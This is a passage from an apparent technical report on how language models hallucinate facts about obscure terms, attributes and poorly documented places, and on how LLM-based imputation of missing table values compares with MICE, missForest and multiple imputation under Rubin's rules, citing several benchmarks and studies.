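|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

The wording of the question strongly affects the answer. GPT-OSS 20B rarely accepted that an invented term existed when asked directly, but it gave a place for 73% of the terms when the question was worded as if they existed. A request to fill a table likewise implies that every row is real. For example, asking for Dunley's vaccination rate implies that Dunley exists and has a vaccination rate.

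Neither size nor specialisation reliably prevented hallucination. Llama 3.3 70B described 51% of the invented terms when asked what they meant, about twice the rate of the 8B model. SaulLM 7B, a legal model, hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, against 64% for the general model Jung and Gonen compared it with. However, a medical version of Gemma did much better than the general one. Low rates can also reflect general caution, since Llama 3.1 8B abstained relatively often on real concepts too.

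The results matter for data work only if models treat rare real concepts as they treat invented ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subset, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with those on rare real concepts, but only at 0.31 with those on common ones. This supports using invented items to compare models, and an analyst can plant a few in a table as a test. However, the correlation doesn't show that error rates on invented and rare items are equal. A web search also flagged 4.6% of the invented concepts checked as possibly real, but removing them did not change the findings.

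Newer models still make this mistake. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14% to 20% of made-up names, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for about 5%.

### A known name with an unknown attribute

Tests with invented names don't cover the error in the Karpathy example, where the name is real and familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. In the test on Polish athletes, all four models separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. Yet from the smallest model to the largest, they gave fully correct answers for only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes. A more lenient grader that overlooked harmless omissions and cut-off answers passed 6, 16, 24 and 33. The small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer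 Robert Lewandowski never won.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, measured how errors driven by association differ from ordinary guesses. A model that associates Barack Obama with Chicago may use that association to say correctly that he studied there, or wrongly that he was born there. To find such errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the point where the model writes its answer. They classed an error as driven by association if the block changed the model's predictions more than it did for an average correct answer. About 16% of Llama-3-8B's wrong answers fell into this group.

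Inside the model, association-driven errors look much like correct recall. Methods that read internal states or confidence separated them from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors. Training the model to refuse produced refusals for 82% of the other errors but only 33% of the association-driven ones.

Llama-3-8B still makes more errors overall on obscure subjects. For the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, it was right 5% of the time, and only 1% of its answers were association-driven errors. For the most-viewed, it was right 52% of the time, and 14% of its answers were association-driven errors. If the two refusal rates applied equally to both groups, wrong answers would fall from 95 to about 18 per hundred for obscure subjects and from 48 to about 16 for popular ones. These are rough estimates, since the two rates come from separate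 training runs, but they suggest that refusal training removes most of the difference in the number of wrong answers, and that association drives most of the wrong answers that remain for popular subjects.

SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary for medical coding, gives every diagnosis and procedure a numeric code. A common diagnosis is a familiar concept, but its code is close to an arbitrary fact. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) compared how often models invented codes with how often the concepts occurred in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. Models invented codes more often for rarer concepts, but the tendency was extremely weak. Frequency in discharge summaries is an imperfect guide to frequency in training data, but common concepts clearly gave little protection against invented codes.

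The riskiest cell in a table may therefore be one for an obscure attribute of a well-known entity, even though cells about obscure entities are wrong more often. Suppose Arden is a large city that appears in thousands of training documents, Dunley appears in almost none, and an analyst adds a column for the share of clinics with a working vaccine refrigerator. A model with a default like Claude 3.5 Haiku's might leave Dunley blank but give Arden a figure typical of large cities. The analyst would have less reason to doubt a figure for Arden than one for Dunley, and a check for unfamiliar names alone would not flag it, so obscure columns need checking as much as obscure rows.

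## Facts and figures about well-documented and poorly documented places

Public statistics are a good test of how familiarity affects recall, because the right answers are on record and the same question can be asked about many countries. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) used them to test eight models on Nigeria, the UK and the US. Native speakers of Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as the fertility rate, and translated them into English. The researchers then asked each question about all three countries in all five languages and compared the answers with each country's official figures.

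### A grid of countries and languages

Six of the models are large, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and two are small models fine-tuned on Nigerian languages. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Country asked about | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 50.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 26.6 |
| UK | 49.2 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
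| Nigeria | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 11.2 |

A model may answer a Yorùbá question about Nigeria wrongly because it reads Yorùbá poorly or because it lacks the figure in any language. The grid separates these two causes. In the English column, where language is no obstacle, the models got 50% right on the US and only 20% on Nigeria, so that 30-point gap comes from missing knowledge. Within a row, only the language changes. Moving from English to Yorùbá lowered accuracy by 9 points on Nigeria and by 22 to 24 points on the UK and US, where the models had more knowledge to begin with.

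Afolabi and colleagues also asked the questions in the four Nigerian languages but requested answers in English. Average accuracy changed by less than two points in each language, so writing the answers in those languages wasn't the problem. The models could still have misread some questions. For example, all eight models gave the right age range for the women interviewed in a 2024 survey when asked in English, but only four did when asked in Yorùbá.

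The three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, got 66% to 79% right on the UK and US in English but only 28% or 29% on Nigeria. The best score on Nigeria in any language was 31%.

Those scores depend heavily on one source, Nigeria's 2024 Demographic and Health Survey, which supplies 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers. The survey's final report came out in 2025. The two small models are built on Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, so its training can't have included that report. Afolabi and colleagues argue that the age of the data doesn't explain the gap, because the models did no better on the 2006 census (9.2%) than on the 2024 survey (8.6%). But only three questions concern that census, and one of those is about how many population classifications it used, which is an obscure detail however old the data is. The date of the survey may still account for part of the gap, at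 least in older models.

### Figures that sit in tables

To find out whether Nigeria is typical, the researchers built English question sets for all 54 African countries and gave them to Claude Opus 5. It got 98% right on politics, 96% on culture and 26% on official statistics. The politics and culture questions cover facts such as capitals, leaders and landmarks, and a test with only those questions would make the model appear to know Africa well.

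Afolabi and colleagues think the format of the statistics explains the difference. The figures are all public, but they are in tables in PDF reports, and training text is mostly prose. British and American statistics also come in tables, so this explanation holds only if news stories and other prose repeat the British and American figures far more often. That seems likely, but the study didn't test it.

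Part of the difficulty is with numbers in general. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 models and model configurations on questions about US counties. The best results, both with web search, were 57% on questions without a numerical answer and 15.5% on census figures such as a county's median household income. A figure counted as correct only if it was within 2% of the true value, which is strict, but many analyses need that precision. Dunley's vaccination rate is more like these county figures than the national ones in NaijaFacts, and a model may lack it even if Dunley is in a well-documented country.

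### Wrong values and blanks

NaijaFacts measures missing knowledge, but it can't show how many wrong answers are invented figures, because Afolabi and colleagues also count refusals as wrong. Their prompt asks for only the answer. Claude Opus 5 missed 72% of the Nigerian questions in English, and those misses could be any mix of invented figures and refusals.

Two other benchmarks record abstentions separately. *KGHaluBench* (2026) checks whether a model's response matches the description of the entity it was asked about, and Gao and colleagues report how often each model answered. The last column below shows the hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis uses, which excludes correct answers from the count.

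| | Test | Right | Wrong | No answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | *KGHaluBench* | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-9B | *KGHaluBench* | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | Gao and colleagues, census figures | 6.2% | 33.6% | 60.2% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | Gao and colleagues, census figures | 6.2% | 93.8% | 0% | 100% |

The GPT-4o row assumes that its accuracy is a share of all the questions. If it is a share of the answered ones, the hallucination rate is 38%. Either way, the two OpenAI models had about the same knowledge of county figures, but the newer one supplied a wrong figure nearly three times as often. GPT-4o was the only model in that study that answered fewer than 75% of the numerical questions. All four models in the table are old, but their results show why you can't tell from a low score on a poorly documented place how many false values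 a model would put in a dataset.

These comparisons also don't show whether a model leaves more blanks when a place is less familiar. The legal study by Curran and colleagues suggests that the models it tested did not. Lawyers checked 300 summaries of the law for each city and found errors in 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. The rates of serious errors were 24%, 37% and 46%, respectively. The prompt let the models reply that no written law applied, which isn't quite an abstention because it may be true, and they gave that reply 9% to 10% of the time for all three cities.

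The level of government mattered too. The models made errors 39% of the time when they cited Australia's Fair Work Act, a national employment law, and all 32 times they cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales. Curran and colleagues suggest that training data contains more about the laws of larger jurisdictions. Results may also differ between cities because a few large codes cover most of the Californian questions. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, compared with 62 for Sydney and 78 for London.

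Only 0.5% of the responses named a law that doesn't exist. Most errors were a wrong section number or summary for a real law, so an analyst who checked only that each cited law exists would miss almost all of them.

### Maps of large cities

Model accuracy also varies among the world's best-known cities. In *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested models with multiple-choice questions about roads, areas and places such as cafés and libraries. All seven models compared on New York, Beijing and London scored highest on New York. Scores were also lower in less-represented regions.

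The three Chinese models in that comparison did better on Beijing than on London, while three of the four American ones did better on London. Afolabi and colleagues found no such home advantage for American models on US statistics, but they did not ask about China. The city results are noisy. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model, scored 43% on Beijing and GPT-4o scored 44%, while random guessing scored 36%.

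Models wrongly chose "None of the other options" more often than Wang and colleagues had expected, relative to how often they picked an invented place. This fits the earlier observation that fixed options reduce outlandish answers. When the researchers added a "Cannot Determine" option, models that often chose it tended to fall in the ranking, as they would under any grading that marks answers only right or wrong.

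### How much people have written about a place

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that models hallucinate more about entities that appear less often in their training data, as the theory of rare facts predicts. Later models still show this pattern. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 for factual accuracy on well-known entities and between 0.50 and 0.63 on rare ones. The same study found no clear effect of an entity's location. Location may therefore matter mainly because it affects how much people write about a place.

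The effect of popularity differs between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped entities by popularity, measured by how many statements Wikidata holds about them. In every group, between 51% and 54% of Llama 4 Scout's statements were correct, so popularity made almost no difference to its accuracy.

When a model gives a confident wrong answer about a rare fact, the right answer is often far down its list of candidates. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured this in small models by ranking every token that could begin the answer. For obscure entities, the token that began the true answer had a median rank of 42 in Mistral-7B and was outside the top 100 about a third of the time. For common entities, it was outside the top 100 in fewer than 8.3% of cases. Asking such a model again would seldom produce the true answer.

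A benchmark's overall score can hide these differences. *ListQA* (2026) found that models of every family and size did worst on African and Asian content. But 78% of its questions concern North America, so a model could improve its total score and still do poorly on the places an analyst wants to study.

### Errors that follow income and internet use

An earlier benchmark, *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024), measured the size of models' errors. It asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics on about 200 countries, excluded responses without a usable number, and divided each error by the larger of the true value and the model's value. Writing 84% when Dunley's true value is 52% would score 32/84 = 0.38. The average error was 0.35 for high-income countries and 0.48 for low-income ones, and 18 of the 20 models did worst on the low-income group. This measure magnifies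 errors when the true value is small, as with a poor country's carbon emissions per person, so it may overstate the gap. The gap is still in the same direction as in NaijaFacts, which used much newer models.

Web search cut one model's average error from 0.42 to 0.23 and the gap in error between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02. This suggests that the figures may be public but that the model learned them poorly in training. The World Bank publishes comparable figures for nearly every country, which probably helped. On US county figures, search raised GPT-4.1's accuracy only from 6.2% to 15.5%.

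Errors can also vary with a country's income when a model estimates a value it hasn't memorised. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, asked four models to predict survey results from 125 countries. The survey asked people how many others in their country they thought would give 1% of their income to fight global warming. Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 7.6 percentage points on average when it had only the country's name, and by about 5 when it also had data on people's own willingness to give.

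All four models tended to make smaller errors for countries with higher internet use and national income per person. Internet use explained 8% to 24% of the variation in error between countries, and income explained 11% to 27%, so both are only rough guides to how far an estimate can be trusted. Swapping the country names while keeping the other data changed the average error by less than one point, which suggests that the cause may not be missing facts about each country. The models may instead apply a general rule that happens to fit richer countries better.

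Income predicts accuracy even less well within Africa. Claude Opus 5 got 54% of all questions right for Uganda and 53% for Guinea, but only 47% for South Africa and 29% for Seychelles, which are much richer. An analyst therefore can't assume that a model's values for the wealthier places in a table are reliable.

The errors may also be biased in one direction. Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (*Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, 2024) asked older models to rate places around the world. On measurable topics such as infant mortality, the best ratings put places in roughly the right order. But the models rated poorer places lower on attractiveness, morality and intelligence, where the researchers saw no reason to expect any geographical pattern. A model with the same bias might give Dunley a figure that seems typical of a poor district, which would be too low if Dunley did better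 than its neighbours.

Missing answers may also cluster by region. Hung (2026), in *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, asked Llama-3 8B for eight statistics on each of 213 countries and territories. Of the 30 with the highest refusal rates, more were in Sub-Saharan Africa than in any other region. This is weak evidence, because eight questions per country is a small sample and Angola is both among those 30 and among the 20 countries for which the model most often gave a number or fact.

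These patterns matter most when an analyst compares places. For example, an analyst might ask whether poorer districts vaccinate fewer children. If a model's values for poorer districts are less accurate or tend to be too low, the errors can change the estimated effect of income, and adding more rows won't average them out. Dropping the rows the model left blank doesn't solve the problem either, because those rows may also come mostly from poorer districts.

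## Filling blank cells in known and unknown tables

Statisticians have studied missing data since the 1930s, and their methods start with why a cell is blank. Building on a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin, they distinguish three mechanisms that cause values to be missing. They also judge a filled table by whether an analysis of it gives the right answer, which is different from whether each filled cell is close to the true value. Language models have done well at filling individual cells accurately in well-known public tables. Their results are weaker on artificial tables and when judged by whether an analysis of the filled table gives the right answer.

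### Three reasons for a blank

Suppose the district table has several hundred rows and many of the vaccination rates are missing. They are missing completely at random if every district is equally likely to have a blank, for example because a computer fault wiped a random batch of reports. The remaining districts are then a random sample of all districts, so dropping the incomplete rows makes estimates less precise but doesn't bias them.

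The rates are missing at random if the chance of a blank depends only on values the analyst can see. The name is confusing because the blanks do follow a pattern. For example, districts with one clinic may have more blanks because they have nobody to file the report. Among those districts, though, a low rate is no more likely to be missing than a high one. If one-clinic districts also vaccinate fewer children, the average of the reported rates is too high. The analyst can correct for this because the one-clinic districts that reported are probably similar to those that didn't.

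The rates are missing not at random if, after accounting for the visible columns, the chance of a blank still depends on the missing value. For example, officials may withhold a rate because it is embarrassingly low. The one-clinic districts that reported then have higher rates than those that didn't, and a method that learns only from reported rates will fill the blanks with figures that are too high.

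*An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (Fan, 2026) formally defines three types of missing data. Let X be the complete table, X_obs the part the analyst can see, and M the pattern of blanks. Values are missing completely at random if P(M | X) = P(M), and missing at random if P(M | X) = P(M | X_obs). If neither equation holds, they are missing not at random.

Dunley has one clinic and a rate of 52%, so its blank fits either of the last two mechanisms. The table can't show which one applies, because that depends on the missing values. Completely random blanks are uncommon in practice. *Comparison of Imputation Strategies for Incomplete Electronic Health Data* gives the example of intensive care, where the sickest patients may be unable to undergo some tests and so have the most gaps in their records.

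### Why one good guess per cell is not enough

Näf (2026) quotes the maxim "imputation is not prediction" in *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation* to explain the most common mistake in imputation. Suppose 60% of nurses in a certain kind of district say their clinic has enough vaccine, and 100 similar nurses left the question blank. Filling in "yes" every time gets about 60 of the 100 right. Drawing "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4 gets only about 52 right. But always filling in "yes" leaves out the 40% who would report shortages, while random draws preserve the split.

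Näf simulated 5,000 pairs of values and removed about half the values of one variable. Filling each blank with its predicted value put all the filled points on a straight line, without the natural scatter. A regression on the completed data then gave a slope of about 1.5, when the true slope was 1. Filling each blank with a random draw from around its predicted value instead gave a slope of 1.03.

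Multivariate imputation by chained equations (MICE) starts with rough values in all the blanks. It then takes each column with blanks in turn, fits a model that predicts it from the other columns, and usually replaces the column's filled-in values with random draws from the model's predicted distribution. It repeats this cycle several times. The prediction model can vary, and Näf points out that some versions of MICE fill in the prediction itself instead of a draw, which gives them the fault just described.

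Because the values are draws, running MICE again gives a different completed table. In multiple imputation, the analyst makes several such tables, runs the same analysis on each, and combines the results with Rubin's rules. The combined estimate is the average of the separate ones, and its variance is

T = U + (1 + 1/m)B.

Here m is the number of completed tables. U, the average squared standard error from the separate analyses, is the uncertainty that would remain if no cell were blank. B, the variance of the estimates between tables, adds the uncertainty due to the blanks, and the factor 1 + 1/m allows for the small number of tables.

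Suppose an analyst fills the district table five times and estimates how strongly vaccination rates rise with the number of clinics. The five estimates are 0.40, 0.44, 0.36, 0.42 and 0.38, and U is 0.0025. The estimates average 0.40, and their squared deviations from that average add up to 0.0040. Dividing by m − 1 = 4 gives B = 0.0010. So T = 0.0025 + 1.2 × 0.0010 = 0.0037, and the standard error is its square root, 0.061. The 95% interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.52.

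If the five fills were identical, the five estimates would be too. B would be zero and the standard error would be 0.050, as if the analyst had known every rate. The interval would shrink to between 0.30 and 0.50, although the analyst would have no more information about the blank cells than before.

A language model at low temperature comes close to this case. For Dunley, MICE might draw 48%, 71%, 63%, 55% and 76%, a spread that shows the analyst how weakly the other columns predict the missing value. A model at a temperature of 0.1 would probably write 84% five times. A higher temperature produces more variety, and van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, treats repeated sampling from a model as a counterpart to multiple imputation. However, the variety isn't guaranteed to match the real uncertainty.

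Rubin's rules require that the draws also reflect uncertainty about the imputation model itself, and that this model be compatible with the later analysis. *Robust variance estimation for multiple imputation using predictive mean matching* (2026) explains that intervals can be too narrow or too wide if these conditions fail. The rules also can't correct bias. If a method's draws for low-coverage districts all centre on 80%, the combined estimate will be wrong even if the analyst calculates T correctly.

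### Twenty public tables and nine artificial ones

Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*, made one of the broadest comparisons of language models with statistical methods. To get tables the models probably knew, they asked Gemini to suggest 20 public datasets from fields such as healthcare, finance, law and education. The list included Iris, a table of flower measurements used in many tutorials, and the Cleveland heart disease data. For unfamiliar tables, they generated nine synthetic ones with a standard software tool. These had 131 to 1,000 rows, and their columns had no real-world meaning.

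The researchers removed 5%, 10% or 20% of the values under each of the three mechanisms. Five language models from 2025 filled the blanks: Gemini 3.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 Nano, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Mistral's Devstral 2. The six other methods included MICE and missForest, which predicts missing values with many decision trees.

Each request to a language model contained a window of 40 rows and 10 columns, and successive windows covered the whole table. Iris needed one request per test fold, while the largest table, on reoffending, needed 93. The temperature was 0.1, and web search was off for the models that offered it.

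The error measure is the root mean square error divided by the range of the column:

NRMSE = √[(1/N) Σ(ŷ_i − y_i)²] / (y_max − y_min).

Suppose a model writes 88% for Corran and 84% for Dunley in the original five-row table. The errors are 2 and 32 points, so the root mean square error is √[(4 + 1,024)/2] = 22.7. The true rates range from 52% to 91%, a range of 39 points, so the NRMSE is 22.7/39 = 0.58. Nearly all of the error comes from Dunley, because squaring gives large errors more weight.

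On the public tables, with 20% of values missing completely at random, Gemini 3.0 Flash had an error of 0.185 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.188, compared with 0.242 for missForest, the best traditional method, and 0.292 for MICE. Across all the public results, both language models beat every traditional method by a statistically significant margin. Their error also grew less as more values went missing. When the missing share rose from 5% to 20%, Gemini's error rose from 0.150 to 0.185, while MICE's rose from 0.174 to 0.292.

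MICE did better than Gemini on the synthetic tables, with an error of 0.169 against 0.208 when values were missing completely at random. Mangussi and colleagues pooled all three missing rates for these tables, so the figures aren't comparable with the scores above, which are for the 20% rate. To make them comparable, the next table averages the scores on the public data over the three rates.

| | Completely at random: public | synthetic | At random: public | synthetic | Not at random: public | synthetic |
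|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.169 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.422 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.172 | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.257 | 0.358 | 0.433 |
| missForest | 0.217 | 0.188 | 0.253 | 0.224 | 0.437 | 0.425 |
| MICE | 0.226 | 0.169 | 0.245 | 0.160 | 0.447 | 0.429 |

Both language models had larger errors on the synthetic tables in every setting. But under the first two mechanisms, much of the reversal comes from MICE doing far better on the synthetic tables than on the public ones. Three of the nine tables are named after a setting that duplicates columns, which probably helped MICE, because a regression can recover a blank cell's value exactly from a copy in another column. The third mechanism gives clearer evidence against the language models, since their errors rose sharply while those of the other two methods hardly changed.

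The differences on the synthetic tables are also uncertain. The scores of 0.169 and 0.208 differ by 0.039, and their spreads of 0.137 and 0.134 are each more than three times that. A paired comparison might still show a consistent difference, because the methods filled the same tables, but Mangussi and colleagues report significance tests only for the public data.

### Whether unfamiliarity caused hallucination

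Mangussi and colleagues conclude that hallucination is more likely when a table is unfamiliar to the model. Their direct evidence is a count of failed outputs on the synthetic tables. If a model returned a table with the wrong number of columns, invalid entries or broken formatting, the program retried up to three times. If every retry failed, it filled the blanks with column means and recorded a failure. This happened in 14.94% of cases for GPT-4.1 Nano, 1.85% for Devstral 2 and 0% for the other three models.

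Those failures have little to do with hallucinated values. A missing column is easy to spot, but a neat table with an invented 84% for Dunley passes the check. The prompt forbade the models to write "NaN" (a standard code for a missing number) or "?", and the program treated "NaN" as an invalid entry. Leaving Dunley blank would therefore have added to the hallucination count, while inventing a figure would not. The failure rates cover only the synthetic tables, so they can't show that failures were rarer on familiar ones.

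The error scores are better evidence, but they measure the quality of fills that the researchers knew were estimates, not hallucinated values. The scores do indicate that an analyst who passes off a model's fills as data will probably introduce larger errors in tables like the synthetic ones.

It is still unclear whether the models' advantage came from familiarity with the known tables or from the meaning of their columns. From a column name such as "resting blood pressure", a model can infer what range to expect and how the value relates to age. The synthetic tables were unfamiliar and also lacked such clues, whereas a hospital's private records are unfamiliar but contain them. Mangussi and colleagues write that the models' advantage does not carry over to private data, but they did not test any.

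Familiarity didn't guarantee success on the public tables either. At least one language model beat all the traditional methods in every setting on Iris, Wine, the Cleveland heart data and four other tables. No language model won in any setting on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which Gemini had also suggested. That table has more than 30 columns, so no single request could include a whole row. Mangussi and colleagues suggest that splitting the table broke up the relationships between columns, which seems plausible.

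### Separating recall from inference

A model can fill a cell in the Iris dataset correctly because it remembers the row, because it knows how petals and sepals relate, or because it finds a pattern in the rows it has been given. Only the last two abilities would help with a new table. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) developed ways to tell these abilities apart, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

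They began with four tests of memorisation:

- In the header test, the model sees the first rows of a data file and has to continue it word for word.
- In the row completion test, it sees several consecutive rows from the middle of the file and has to write the next one.
- In the feature completion test, it sees a row without one highly distinctive value, such as a name or a measurement with many decimals, and has to supply that value.
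- In the first token test, it has to supply only the first token of the next row, and the researchers compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common token.

A model can't work out the exact digits of a random measurement by reasoning, so reproducing them is strong evidence that it saw the data in training. GPT-4 could reproduce all of Iris and Wine, two of the tables on which language models always won in the study by Mangussi and colleagues. Recall could therefore explain those wins, although GPT-4's result doesn't prove that Gemini 3.0 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.5 remembered the tables.

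Bordt and colleagues then changed how the data looked while keeping the prediction problem nearly the same. The perturbed version alters a few unimportant digits and disguises names and ID numbers. The task version also renames the columns, rounds the numbers and leaves out the dataset's name. The statistical version replaces column names with X1, X2 and so on, and rescales all the values. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on the Titanic passenger list, which it had memorised, and on ACS Income, a newer census dataset that it showed no sign of having memorised.

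| Version | Titanic | ACS Income |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 78% |
| Perturbed | 82% | 78% |
| Task | 80% | 77% |
| Statistical | 65% | 57% |

Changing a few digits and the names lowered GPT-4's score by 14 points on the Titanic data but did not lower it on ACS Income, so recall accounted for much of its original Titanic score. Its score fell sharply on both datasets between the task version and the statistical version, in which the columns lose their meaning. The drop on ACS Income shows that a model can use general knowledge about jobs and incomes in a table it hasn't memorised.

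The contrast was even greater in financial forecasts. GPT-4 was given 20 days of NASDAQ share index values and predicted the next day's. Its typical error was 0.07% for 2020, which its training data covered, and 1.30% for 2022, which came after the cutoff. Repeating the previous day's value gave an error of 1.20% for 2022.

Using the same four versions would improve the experiment by Mangussi and colleagues. If Gemini's error on the public tables stayed near 0.185 after a slight perturbation, exact recall could not explain its lead. If the error then rose sharply in the statistical version, the lead would more likely come from the meaning of the columns. The synthetic tables resemble only the statistical version, so they can't separate the two explanations. Tables published after a model's training cutoff would complete the comparison, since they are unfamiliar but their columns still have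 meaning.

Memorisation tests can miss much of a model's prior exposure to a table. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) gave smaller open models the four tests on Adult, a widely used census table, and no model completed any of 250 rows. They then used multiple-choice questions, in which the model saw a row with a fifth of its columns hidden and picked the true values from five options. On these questions, all six models in their final listing showed prior exposure to Adult. The researchers found signs of exposure to four of the eight public datasets they tested.

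The questions also come in altered versions. One shuffles each column separately, which keeps the frequency of each value but separates values that belonged to the same row. Another swaps values within columns, and a third replaces names and categories with codes. Accuracy on the Titanic data stayed fairly high after shuffling but fell after swapping or coding, so the models relied partly on how common each value is and partly on what the labels mean.

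Silvestri and colleagues count a model as exposed if it does significantly better than random guessing on the real table. A model could pass that test using only the general pattern that first-class tickets cost more, even if the passenger list was not in its training data. The comparison between versions of the table is therefore more useful than this rule for separating recall from inference. The method also can't prove that a table is new to a model, since it found no sign of exposure to a mushroom dataset that has been public for decades.

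Few researchers check whether a model's test data was in its training data. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) found only one paper on language models built for tables that explicitly examined this. High scores on public tables are therefore weak evidence of how well a model will fill blank cells in an analyst's own tables.

### Survey answers and interval coverage

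In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) tested whether analyzing a filled table gives correct results. They imputed more than 5 million answers from American and German surveys, using six open language models and several statistical methods.

The main experiment used 140 questions from 14 American surveys. For each question, the researchers took 500 respondents and deleted half of their answers. Each method filled the gaps, usually five times. The researchers then estimated how strongly the answers were related to political ideology, using Rubin's rules to combine the results, and checked whether the 95% interval contained the value calculated from everyone who had answered. The share of intervals that contain this value is called interval coverage, and it should be 95%.

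They compared 84 prompt designs on a separate survey. In the best one, the prompt includes up to 100 similar respondents who did answer, and the model outputs a probability for each answer option. The program then draws from those probabilities, which keeps the model from repeating its single most likely answer. The main version of MICE used predictive mean matching, which finds the respondents with the closest predicted values and copies the actual answer of one of them. TabPFN is a model trained in advance specifically for tables.

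| | Completely at random | At random | Not at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICE with predictive mean matching | 96% | 95% | 88% |
| TabPFN | 94% | 89% | 86% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 examples | 91% | 88% | 88% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 100 examples | 84% | 78% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120b, no examples | 76% | 65% | 78% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no examples | 64% | 60% | 68% |
| Dropping incomplete rows | 96% | 91% | 89% |

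With 100 examples, the larger language model's median error in the estimated relationship was within 0.004 of MICE's under every missing-data mechanism. But its intervals were 16% to 27% narrower than MICE's and missed the true value more often. Both language models did much worse without examples, so they relied heavily on the supplied context.

Dropping incomplete rows did surprisingly well even when answers were missing not at random, because the blanks depended only on the explanatory variable. A linear regression on the complete rows stays unbiased in that situation. Dropping rows could bias the results if an analyst wanted the average vaccination rate, or if the blanks were in the outcome column.

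Coverage differed widely between topics, which the averages don't show. Coverage for MICE was at least 86% in all 14 surveys. The lowest coverage in any survey was 76% for gpt-oss-120b and 50% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, so half of that model's intervals in that survey missed the true value. The lowest figures came from surveys on race and on gender and leadership. Each survey contributed 50 intervals per method, so chance can't explain a figure as low as 50%.

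The researchers repeated two questions 100 times. The first asked how ambition affects a woman's chances of getting a top executive job. When answers were missing completely at random, MICE intervals covered the true value 93% of the time and Qwen's only 19%. Qwen's estimates were too low by 0.14 on average, a bias that Rubin's rules can't correct, and its intervals extended only 0.10 to either side, so most of them missed the true value. On the second question, about doctored videos and images, Qwen's coverage was 96%, slightly above that of MICE.

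The topic or country also seems to have mattered more than whether the model could have seen the answers. A German election survey from 2025 and a US health survey from late 2024 took place after gpt-oss-120b's training cutoff. With 100 examples, the model's coverage on the health survey was at least 90% under every mechanism. On German elections it was 78% both in 2025 and in 2021, before the cutoff. Each of these surveys contributed only ten questions, however.

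### Why accurate fills can give wrong intervals

Holtdirk and colleagues also tested whether the usual accuracy scores could be used to choose the right method. They ranked the 84 prompt designs for Qwen3-30B-A3B by how well each predicted individual answers, and again by the error and coverage of the final estimate. The two kinds of ranking had a correlation of at most 0.32, and near zero or negative for answers missing not at random. The rankings correlated more strongly with a smaller Qwen model, so the mismatch depends on the model and on how it produces its answers.

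The statistical methods showed the same mismatch between accuracy and coverage. A decision-tree version of MICE predicted answers best under the first two mechanisms, but its coverage was only 80% and 85%. Someone choosing by accuracy would have preferred it to predictive mean matching, whose coverage was 96% and 95%.

NRMSE is an accuracy score too, so Gemini's lead on the public tables doesn't show that an analysis of its completed tables would be valid. Näf warns that such scores favour methods that fill in a single predicted value, because they count the random scatter in a proper draw as error. The warning also applies when an analyst compares methods by hiding some known cells.

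The MICE scores in the study by Mangussi and colleagues have a similar limitation. The researchers used the version in scikit-learn, a Python library, with default parameters. According to scikit-learn's *Imputation of missing values*, that version returns a single completed table and draws random values only if the user turns on an option. The study therefore compared one set of predictions with another and did not test the strengths of multiple imputation.

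### Choosing between a language model and MICE

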